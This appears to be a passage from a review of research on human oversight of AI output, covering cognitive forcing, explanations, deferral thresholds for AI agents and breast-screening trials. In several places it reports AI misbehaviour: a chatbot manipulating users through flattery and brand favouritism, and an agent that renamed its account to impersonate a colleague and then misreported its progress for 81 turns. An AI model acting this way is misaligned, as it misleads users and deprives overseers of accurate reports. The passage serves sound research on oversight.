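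Few participants agreed with the AI. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 ended up with its wrong answer, 58 gave the right one, and 67 chose "medium". The override rate was therefore 83%, but fewer than half of the overrides were correct.

Some evidence favours answering first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise it, were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all.

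### Answering first when the AI gets worse

The experiments above used an AI whose reliability was roughly constant. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined what happens when a good system breaks down. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. Participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

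Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and revise. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52% and those who saw it first scored 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing would have produced about 50%.

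Scores in the last block varied widely between people, so a 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and there is no sign that it helps.

In the answer-first group, participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's advice did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so they could still recognise the heart sounds about as well as before. The process failed when they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell. Their trust in the AI fell too, but only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

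Only 12.5% of participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The AI had been wrong in half of all cases, including all of the last ten, so this is a poor result for any safety plan that depends on users to report problems.

The experiment has important limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5% of the sample, and nearly half of all participants reported no professional experience, although experience did not seem to affect the results. Participants could not examine patients or consult their medical histories. The AI's reliability always fell in the same order within a single session, whereas a real fault might come and go or affect only some patients.

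In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an additional warning that something was wrong. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effects of this mismatch and the AI's errors. But the mismatch alone probably does not explain the answer-first group's low score, because the group based its initial answers on the same mismatched material.

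Forcing also failed in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, described in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). The 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI, and none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of the bias. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, who may most need help from the design.

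### Delayed advice and advice on request

A delay gives people time to form their own view but doesn't require them to do so. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait did about as well as the other forcing designs. At work, however, a reviewer with 1,000 outputs would spend more than eight hours waiting. Reviewers could also answer email during the wait, which participants in a 15-minute experiment have less reason to do.

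A reviewer who asks for advice has usually looked at the case and found it difficult, and may be more interested in the reasons behind the answer. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Do as AI say* (2021), an experiment on chest X-rays, found that physicians often followed wrong advice presented with the case. It suggested giving advice on request instead, noting that doctors normally ask colleagues for an opinion after their own first look.

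The drawback of offering AI advice on request is that people differ in when they choose to ask for it. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 810 people sorted statements about food into facts and myths and could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. How they used it depended on their general decision-making habits. An organisation that offers advice on request will therefore have some staff who rarely look at it and others who ask every time, and the design does little to protect the second group.

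Both patterns also assume that the reviewer can do the task without the AI. That is reasonable when the task is to judge a heart sound or a photograph, but less reasonable when it is to approve a 40-page report the AI drafted, because writing an independent version first would remove most of the reason for using the AI.

### Explanations

A bad explanation can alert a reviewer to a bad answer, but only if the reviewer makes the effort to examine the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Their participants saw how much carbohydrate each ingredient swap suggested by the AI would save, but picked the right ingredient in only 8% of the meals that the AI got wrong. Something similar can happen with language models. *Who Does What?* describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people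 to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of working it out themselves and the benefit of being right. In five studies with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when they made checking easier than doing the task alone. For example, if the AI draws its route through a maze, a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for the exit. A written list of forty turns contains the same information but saves the reviewer very little work.

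In Lijo's model of a worker who checks AI drafts, if an explanation halves the average time needed to find an error, from 5 minutes to 2.5, the share of drafts that go out with an error falls from about 0.85% to 0.42%, provided the worker keeps choosing the best checking time. An explanation that is pleasant to read but does not help the worker find errors has no effect in the model, and in practice may do harm by making the worker less suspicious.

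A designer can also leave out part of the explanation so that the reviewer has to complete it. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. That fits the account based on effort, since a complete solution is easier to check in tasks like these.

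A more basic objection is that an explanation supports only the answer the AI has already chosen. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) makes this criticism of cognitive forcing too, because existing designs still explain only the AI's decision. It proposes software that helps people examine several hypotheses instead. For a scan, this might mean listing the evidence for and against a tumour, a cyst and a harmless shadow. Reviewers would have evidence they could use to disagree with the AI, but also more to read on every case.

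### Uncertainty displays and descriptive flags

An uncertainty display shows reviewers where to concentrate. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and marks 100 outputs as uncertain. If 40 of the errors are among those 100, a reviewer can find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the outputs. The other 10 are among the 900 unmarked outputs, which the display implies are reliable, so the reviewer may be less likely to catch them than without the display. If the AI's confidence has little to do with its errors, reviewers would do better without the display.

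In the meal experiment, adding a line with the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with showing the explanation alone. The experiment tested only one such display in one task, and reviewers cannot tell from a percentage what to look for.

Statements about a system's overall accuracy seem to have more effect, good or bad. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and learned that the program was 68% accurate. They changed their predictions in only a minority of cases. In the heart-sound experiment, participants had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, and many kept following it after that was no longer true. An organisation that shows reviewers an accuracy figure therefore needs to keep it up to date.

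The AI can also describe a case without recommending what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI swayed both groups, but descriptive flags did not. Perhaps this was because participants still had to decide for themselves whether the flag justified calling the police. The design is promising, but it is better suited to systems that support a person's decision than to systems whose output a person has to approve.

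### Questions and written reasons

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain overriding the AI but not agreeing with it, which makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring a reason for both would remove that imbalance and might also make reviewers look for evidence. But people can write a plausible reason for an answer they haven't checked, just as the operators Bainbridge described could log readings without noticing them.

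Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a related requirement. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared presentation material with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. In one group, a separate program monitoring the conversation displayed a warning when it detected manipulation. In another, participants also had to respond in writing. Without any intervention, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. The warning alone reduced this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to respond in writing followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures.

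The experiment split 150 participants into five groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested a response to a warning, not a justification for approving an output. Still, it doesn't support the idea that more writing means more protection. Four out of five participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though the warnings changed what some of them did. Counting user reports would therefore have missed the benefit of the warnings.

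The content of a question may matter more than whether someone has to answer it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied plans, in which an AI lists the steps it intends to take before it starts work. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

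The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Combining the two exercises seemed ineffective or even harmful. But participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. Perhaps looking for an assumption directs attention to what the AI may have misunderstood, while imagining a different step can be interesting without revealing any fault in the actual plan.

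Plans are a sensible place for such questions, because a person can correct a misunderstanding before the AI writes pages of text. But the experiment concerned writing tasks, and the AI may still carry out a good plan incorrectly.

### Time pressure and accountability

Most participants in these experiments had no deadline and did not have to answer for their mistakes. Those who classified heart sounds could replay each recording as often as they liked. In the meal experiment, the best performer in each batch won three dollars. The results therefore do not show how the same designs would perform under pressure. Schlicker and colleagues expect time pressure and competing demands to make oversight harder.

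Lijo's model at least shows why both could matter a great deal. When the AI errs in 10% of drafts, cutting the checking time from the ideal 12 minutes to four raises the share of drafts that go out with an error from 0.85% to about 4.5%. A pattern that uses some of those four minutes, such as a compulsory wait, would have to make the remaining time much more productive to compensate.

In Lijo's example, a purely selfish reviewer who bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed error, while colleagues or customers bear the rest, would not check at all, even if one draft in ten contained an error. Holding reviewers accountable for missed errors would make them bear more of the consequences and bring their interests closer to the organisation's. But a reviewer who is blamed for misses and never for false alarms has a reason to reject too much.

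### Learning from results

Reviewers often find out later what happened, which might teach them when to distrust the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians, who treated 60 fictitious patients with an unproven drug, one after another. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

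In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for patients with the label and 51 for the others, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

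In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. The correct effectiveness rating was zero, but they rated the drug at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

Part of the problem is that the physicians, by following the AI, produced many cases that seemed to confirm its labels and few that could have contradicted them. In the second experiment, a typical participant treated about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover. That looks like success, but about the same share of the untreated patients recovered, five of roughly seven.

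Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI might have been reasonable at first. The disease and drug were invented, so the physicians had no relevant knowledge, and doctors normally have good grounds for following an established classification. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. These circumstances may excuse the early decisions, but they are a weaker excuse for the final ratings, which participants gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiment suggests that telling reviewers how individual cases turned out is not enough. A table comparing recovery with and without treatment for each label would probably have made the error much easier to see, although the experiment did not test one.

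### Rejecting correct advice

People can also make the opposite error. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) studied software that detects a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve from ultrasound measurements. Five cardiologists each read 200 scans with and without the software's result, taking a four-week break between rounds. Independent experts had judged that 100 of the scans showed severe disease.

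The software flagged all 100. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases without it and 83.8% with it, an increase that was not statistically significant. They therefore rejected about one in six of the software's correct flags. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease that lacks one of the usual warning signs, a large pressure difference across the valve. The cardiologists detected 66.4% of these cases without the software and 71.7% with it. They took 4.5 minutes per scan with the software instead of 6.

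If the cardiologists had accepted every flag, they would have overcalled 18 of the 50 scans that the experts had classed as moderate disease. The study also contained an unusually large number of severe cases, which made a flag more trustworthy than it might be in a clinic. If 1,000 patients included 20 severe and 100 moderate cases, the same rates would produce 20 correct flags and 36 wrong ones, and a cardiologist used to those odds would have good reason to be sceptical.

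The study is also small, with five readers from one hospital, and the software's maker sponsored it. A later analysis left out one cardiologist who did not benefit and found a significant improvement among the other four. Since the researchers chose whom to exclude after seeing the results, this is weak evidence that the software helps receptive readers.

Seeing an AI make mistakes may add to the resistance. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on how people take advice, reports that people may then prefer human advice even when the AI is usually better. But people's opinions of AI advice can be a poor guide to how they use it. In the chest X-ray experiment, 138 radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human expert, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. More than a quarter of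 the radiologists made a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong.

When people trust or doubt an AI too much, it is difficult for the two together to outperform the better of them alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

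The heart-sound experiment fits only half of this pattern. In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so their involvement made the result worse. In the later blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI, but they still scored lower with its advice than without it. Having a reviewer who is better than the AI therefore does not guarantee a good joint result if the reviewer does not know that the AI has become the less accurate of the two.

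### Why the results conflict

The results of the cognitive forcing experiments are more consistent than their headline findings suggest. In the meal, court and heart-sound experiments, wrong advice made people less accurate than they were without advice, and forcing did not fully prevent this. The results differ on whether forcing recovers some of the lost accuracy. It clearly did for meals, but not for heart sounds, and the small gain in the first court experiment could have been chance.

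The tasks may explain much of the difference. The meal AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a participant who looked at the photograph again could notice that the rice was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal". Someone who disagreed could replay the recording, but would probably come away with the same impression and doubts. Forcing people to think is more useful when thinking leads them to something they can check. This would also account for why, in the studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped only when they made checking easier.

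The results also depend on what each study compared. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with immediate explanations. People shown immediate explanations gave very few right answers when the AI was wrong, which left a lot of room for improvement. Schlicker and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same unexplained answer.

Reviewers probably make mistakes both when they have too little confidence in themselves and when they have too much. Participants who doubted their ability to classify heart sounds gave up correct answers, while some cardiologists held on to incorrect readings of scans. Telling all reviewers to trust the AI less would help the first group and harm the second. Both would benefit more from knowing how often they are right compared with the AI on a particular kind of case. An organisation can find this out only by testing its reviewers both with and without the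 AI.

Most of the experiments were also short. The meal task took 15 minutes on average, and the people who judged court cases saw at most nine cases. Over months, reviewers who must answer before seeing the AI's answer might keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, or they might learn to enter a careless first answer and wait for the AI's. Researchers can't tell from a single session which would happen.

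Even brief use of a biased AI can affect people's later unaided judgments. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified images in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI, and they kept making the same kind of error after the AI was removed. An organisation that wants an unaided baseline should therefore measure it before its reviewers start working with the system. If it waits and switches the AI off for a day, the reviewers it tests may have already learned the AI's mistakes.

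## Trials that change which cases people review

Laboratory experiments on review mostly change what a person sees about each case. An organisation can also change which cases a person sees. One way is deferral, in which the AI decides some cases and passes the others to a person. The organisation can also use the AI as one of two readers, alert people when they disagree with the AI, or have two people review each case independently. Breast-screening programmes have tried versions of all these methods on large numbers of women.

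### How to set a deferral rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out a rule for when a machine that sorts inputs into categories should decline to answer, but the rule depends only on the machine's uncertainty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, also took the person's accuracy into account, because the person may do even worse than the machine on a difficult case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a method for training the AI together with the rule for deferring to a person. Given enough data, this method produces the best possible rule.

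CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and colleagues published in 2023, learns from past cases when clinicians do better than an existing AI, without changing the AI itself. On UK breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, with the same share of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. These figures come from replaying old cases, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if CoDoC chose which cases they reviewed.

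To set a simple rule of this kind, an organisation collects cases for which it knows the right answer, has the AI and its reviewers answer them separately, and groups the results by the AI's confidence. Suppose 1,000 cases come out like this:

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI right | Reviewers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 500 | 96% | 92% |
| 70–89% | 300 | 88% | 89% |
| Below 70% | 200 | 65% | 80% |

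The AI alone gets 874 cases right and the reviewers alone get 887. If people decide the 200 cases with the lowest confidence and the AI decides the rest, the total rises to 904. Passing on the middle group as well would mean 300 more reviews for just three more right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Deferring a group of cases pays if

(reviewers' accuracy − AI's accuracy) × cost of an error > cost of a review.

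In the least confident group, the difference is 15 points, so review is worthwhile if an error costs more than about seven times as much as a review. In the middle group, the difference is one point, so an error would have to cost more than 100 times as much as a review. In the most confident group, handing the decision to people would do harm even if their time were free.

The reviewers' accuracy has to be measured on the kind of cases the rule will send them, because those are harder than average. The reviewers in the example are right 88.7% of the time overall, but a manager who assumed that rate for the deferred cases would expect about 921 right answers instead of 904.

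Even if reviewers' performance is measured on the right cases, it may change once the rule is in force. More than a third of the AI's answers in the deferred group are wrong, so reviewers may become more alert to errors. But with no easy cases between the hard ones, they may also tire and lose their sense of what a normal case looks like. The rule also leaves 56 of the AI's 126 errors among the 800 cases that nobody reviews.

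### What review costs for AI agents

*READY or Not* applies a deferral rule to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Researchers at the company Scale AI and two universities ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to search a patient's records and decide whether the patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and a threshold determined whether the system accepted the answer or sent it to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

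R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end in a right answer.

The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's threshold, picking the one that needed the least review to reach a reliability target plus a five-point safety margin. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability met the target. Across the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46% without it. A threshold that just reaches the target on the cases used to choose it will therefore often fail on new ones.

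Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review to meet a 76% target. The error rates below for unreviewed answers are calculated from the formula.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Errors among unreviewed answers | about 16% | about 22% |
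| Lowest reviewer success rate that would still qualify | 67.7% | 80.5% |

For every 1,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet, or 24 hours of a clinician's time at 15 minutes each, because Sonnet's confidence was a better guide to its errors. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet had stated higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Chance would give 50%, so neither result is strong.

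The size of the gap in review depends partly on which thresholds were available. Both systems exceeded the target reliability, and a system that states only a few confidence levels can exceed it by a lot. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 and a more informative confidence score, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest usable threshold gave much higher reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Sonnet's advantage over GPT-5.4 is more convincing because Sonnet needed less review and had higher estimated reliability.

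A bigger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that review would produce a right answer 90% of the time, whichever cases the rule selected. When they lowered this to 80%, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 76%. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and agents are less accurate than that, no threshold can deliver more than 90% reliability. A reliability target of 76% is low for clinical work, because it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong.

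### When the AI is confidently wrong

Deferral catches an error only if something marks the case as doubtful. In the clinical audits, the Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so no confidence threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those cases.

Agents can also fail without noticing available evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those runs. An agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the 95 runs, and none of the responses removed the error.

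They also describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner through a company chat. It changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. These reports were consistent with the agent's beliefs, so asking how confident it was might not have helped.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results cannot show how often a monitor looking for contradictory evidence would interrupt a successful one. The results do suggest that a deferral rule should use more than the agent's own confidence. For example, a separate program could compare the agent's conclusions with what its tools returned. Software faults should also trigger review automatically. In 26 of one system's 58 failed runs, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and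 the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

A threshold can also become wrong when the cases change. Google tested its mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms and then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new cases differed enough that the threshold needed resetting. An organisation could look for this problem by having people review a random sample of the cases its rule accepts. If 16% of Sonnet's accepted audits were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about 16 errors, so the check need not involve many reviews.

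### The MASAI trial

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, and disagreements are settled by discussion. Most scans show no cancer, so radiologists spend a lot of time finding very few cases. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested whether an AI could decide which scans need the second reading.

The trial assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. At least one radiologist read every scan, so this is a milder form of deferral than the one in the clinical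 audits.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues counted 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without.

Finding more cancers at screening is not enough to show that the screening is better, because some of them might never have caused harm. A more useful measure is interval cancers, which come to light after a screening that did not find them and before the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these final results:

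| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show a reduction. AusDoc's headline overstates the evidence. The rates reflect only about 82 and 93 cancers, so even a trial of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

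The share of cancers found at screening was higher in the AI group, and the difference was statistically significant. The improvement appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started, which is some reassurance that the AI was not merely finding harmless disease.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop many second readings without losing accuracy, but weaker evidence about how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. The AI group had both the new division of work and help with detection, so the trial cannot separate their effects. If radiologists reading low-risk scans alone often deferred to the score, the help with detection on other scans might have made up for any cancers they missed. The trial also covered one screening round in one country, so it cannot show what happens after radiologists have worked this way for ten years.

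### An alert when radiologist and AI disagree

The German PRAIM study tested an alert that appears only after the radiologist has made a decision. In the study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), 119 radiologists read scans from 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, labelled more than half of all scans "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5% but did not show this at first. If a radiologist called one of those scans normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

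This design adds a step to the practice of answering before seeing the AI's advice. After radiologists commit to a view, the AI intervenes only in the few cases where its assessment strongly conflicts with theirs. Their first view was not completely independent, however, because a missing "normal" label already hinted at the AI's assessment.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert. The alert appeared only for the 2,233 that radiologists had not already marked as suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, since a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of these cancers.

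The radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts. These decisions may have spared women unnecessary tests, or they may have missed cancers. Finding out which will take two to three years of follow-up. The results were published before that follow-up was complete, so they also lack a figure for interval cancers.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and they recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group. But ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

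The adjustment matters a lot because PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans the AI had labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer initially could not zoom in on all four images at once. This left more of the suspicious scans in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and weight the results by who read the scan and whether the AI had labelled it normal. Several checks supported the adjusted result, but weighting cannot rule out that something the researchers did not record also influenced the radiologists' choices. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the software's maker.

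The study's counts suggest that the "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful. Among scans with that label, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 scans in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The difference may instead be due to chance or selection, since there were so few cancers and radiologists chose their own scans. The median reading time in the AI viewer was 16 seconds for scans labelled normal, 30 seconds for unlabelled ones and 99 seconds for those the AI rated highly suspicious.

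Those reading times also affect how much work deferral can save. If the AI cleared every scan labelled normal, radiologists would read 59% fewer scans in the AI group. Their reading time would fall by only about 46%, because they spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and that recalls would have fallen by 15%. Nobody would have found the 20 cancers in scans labelled normal, but radiologists recalled 1,905 women to find them. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole.

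### The AI as second reader

Replacing one radiologist with an AI halves the number of human readings, but people still have to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, with mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres. They combined the first radiologist's original decision with a Google AI's. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that required it under each centre's rules.

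The new arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers, but it increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, the counts imply a saving of about a third of total time instead of half. Warren and colleagues put the saving at 40%.

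Arbitration also removed most of the AI's potential advantage. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings and 34% of those found at the next screening. Arbitration reduced these shares to 9% and 8%, not much better than with two human readers. In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged for recall.

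The arbitrators had good reasons to overrule the AI in some cases. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the overruled cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, and in another 20 it had marked the cancer but also other areas, which would make it harder to believe. Arbitration also cut the share of healthy women recalled from 11.8% to 3.2%. But in 24 cases the arbitrators rejected the AI's finding even though it had marked only the cancer, so a better AI would not have helped those women unless the arbitrators also accepted its findings.

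Because the study used old scans, the arbitrators' decisions had no consequences for patients, and they might decide differently in live screening.

A programme can instead keep both radiologists and add the AI as another reader. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) found that in live screening this could detect 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. This suits a programme whose main aim is to miss fewer cancers, but it adds work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which covers the UK's GEMINI study, compared several arrangements and found that the main one could detect 10.4% more cancers while reducing workload by up to 31%. It suggests that each site choose an arrangement according to its priorities. That seems sensible, given how much the extra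 arbitration varied between just two centres.

### Two human readers

A second person is most useful when their errors differ from the first person's. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers independently, together they miss only 4%. If the second copies the first, the pair costs twice as much as one reader and still misses 20%.

English breast screening provides unusually good evidence on whether second readers copy first readers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed data on 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. At some centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Second readers who could see that the first had recalled a woman were more likely to recall her too than those who could not see the decision. When both readers recall a woman, her case can skip arbitration, so copying can remove that check as well as the independent second opinion. Hiding the first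 decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Hiding it is therefore a simple improvement, although *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK reporting systems let second readers reveal it.

People seem to copy an AI less readily than they copy a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the scans of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with marks from a first reader. The researchers randomly varied whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was an AI. Telling second readers whether the marks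 came from an AI or a radiologist raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists and the second readers removed only some of them. The second readers' extra suspicion also led them to dismiss 13 of the AI's correct marks.

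Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. A reviewer who starts from someone else's answer is probably better at rejecting what it contains than at noticing what it leaves out, because a missed cancer leaves no mark to check. The study had few readers and a very high share of cancers, so its exact rates are a poor guide to ordinary screening.

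### Using these patterns in other work

Breast screening suits these designs better than many other kinds of work. Where two professionals already read every scan, a programme can remove one reading and still have a person look at each case. Biopsies and later screenings reveal many of the errors. A company that uses an agent to process insurance claims may have only one reviewer, and may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim. It should measure its own error rates before expecting MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload.

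The company can do that with a silent run, as a hospital can for a new model version. Staff continue to review every claim without seeing the AI's answer or the rule's decision. After a few thousand claims, the company would know how often the AI was wrong on the cases it would have decided alone, provided someone settles the disagreements between staff and the AI and checks a sample of the agreements.

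Old records can show what would have happened under a different rule only if people step in after the agent has finished, because a correction made partway through a task changes what the agent does next. *READY or Not* points out that rules for stepping in during a task need testing in new runs or simulations, with either real or simulated people intervening. That makes each candidate rule more expensive to test, and a simulated reviewer may not miss the same things as a real one.

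## Usage records and field studies of people supervising AI agents

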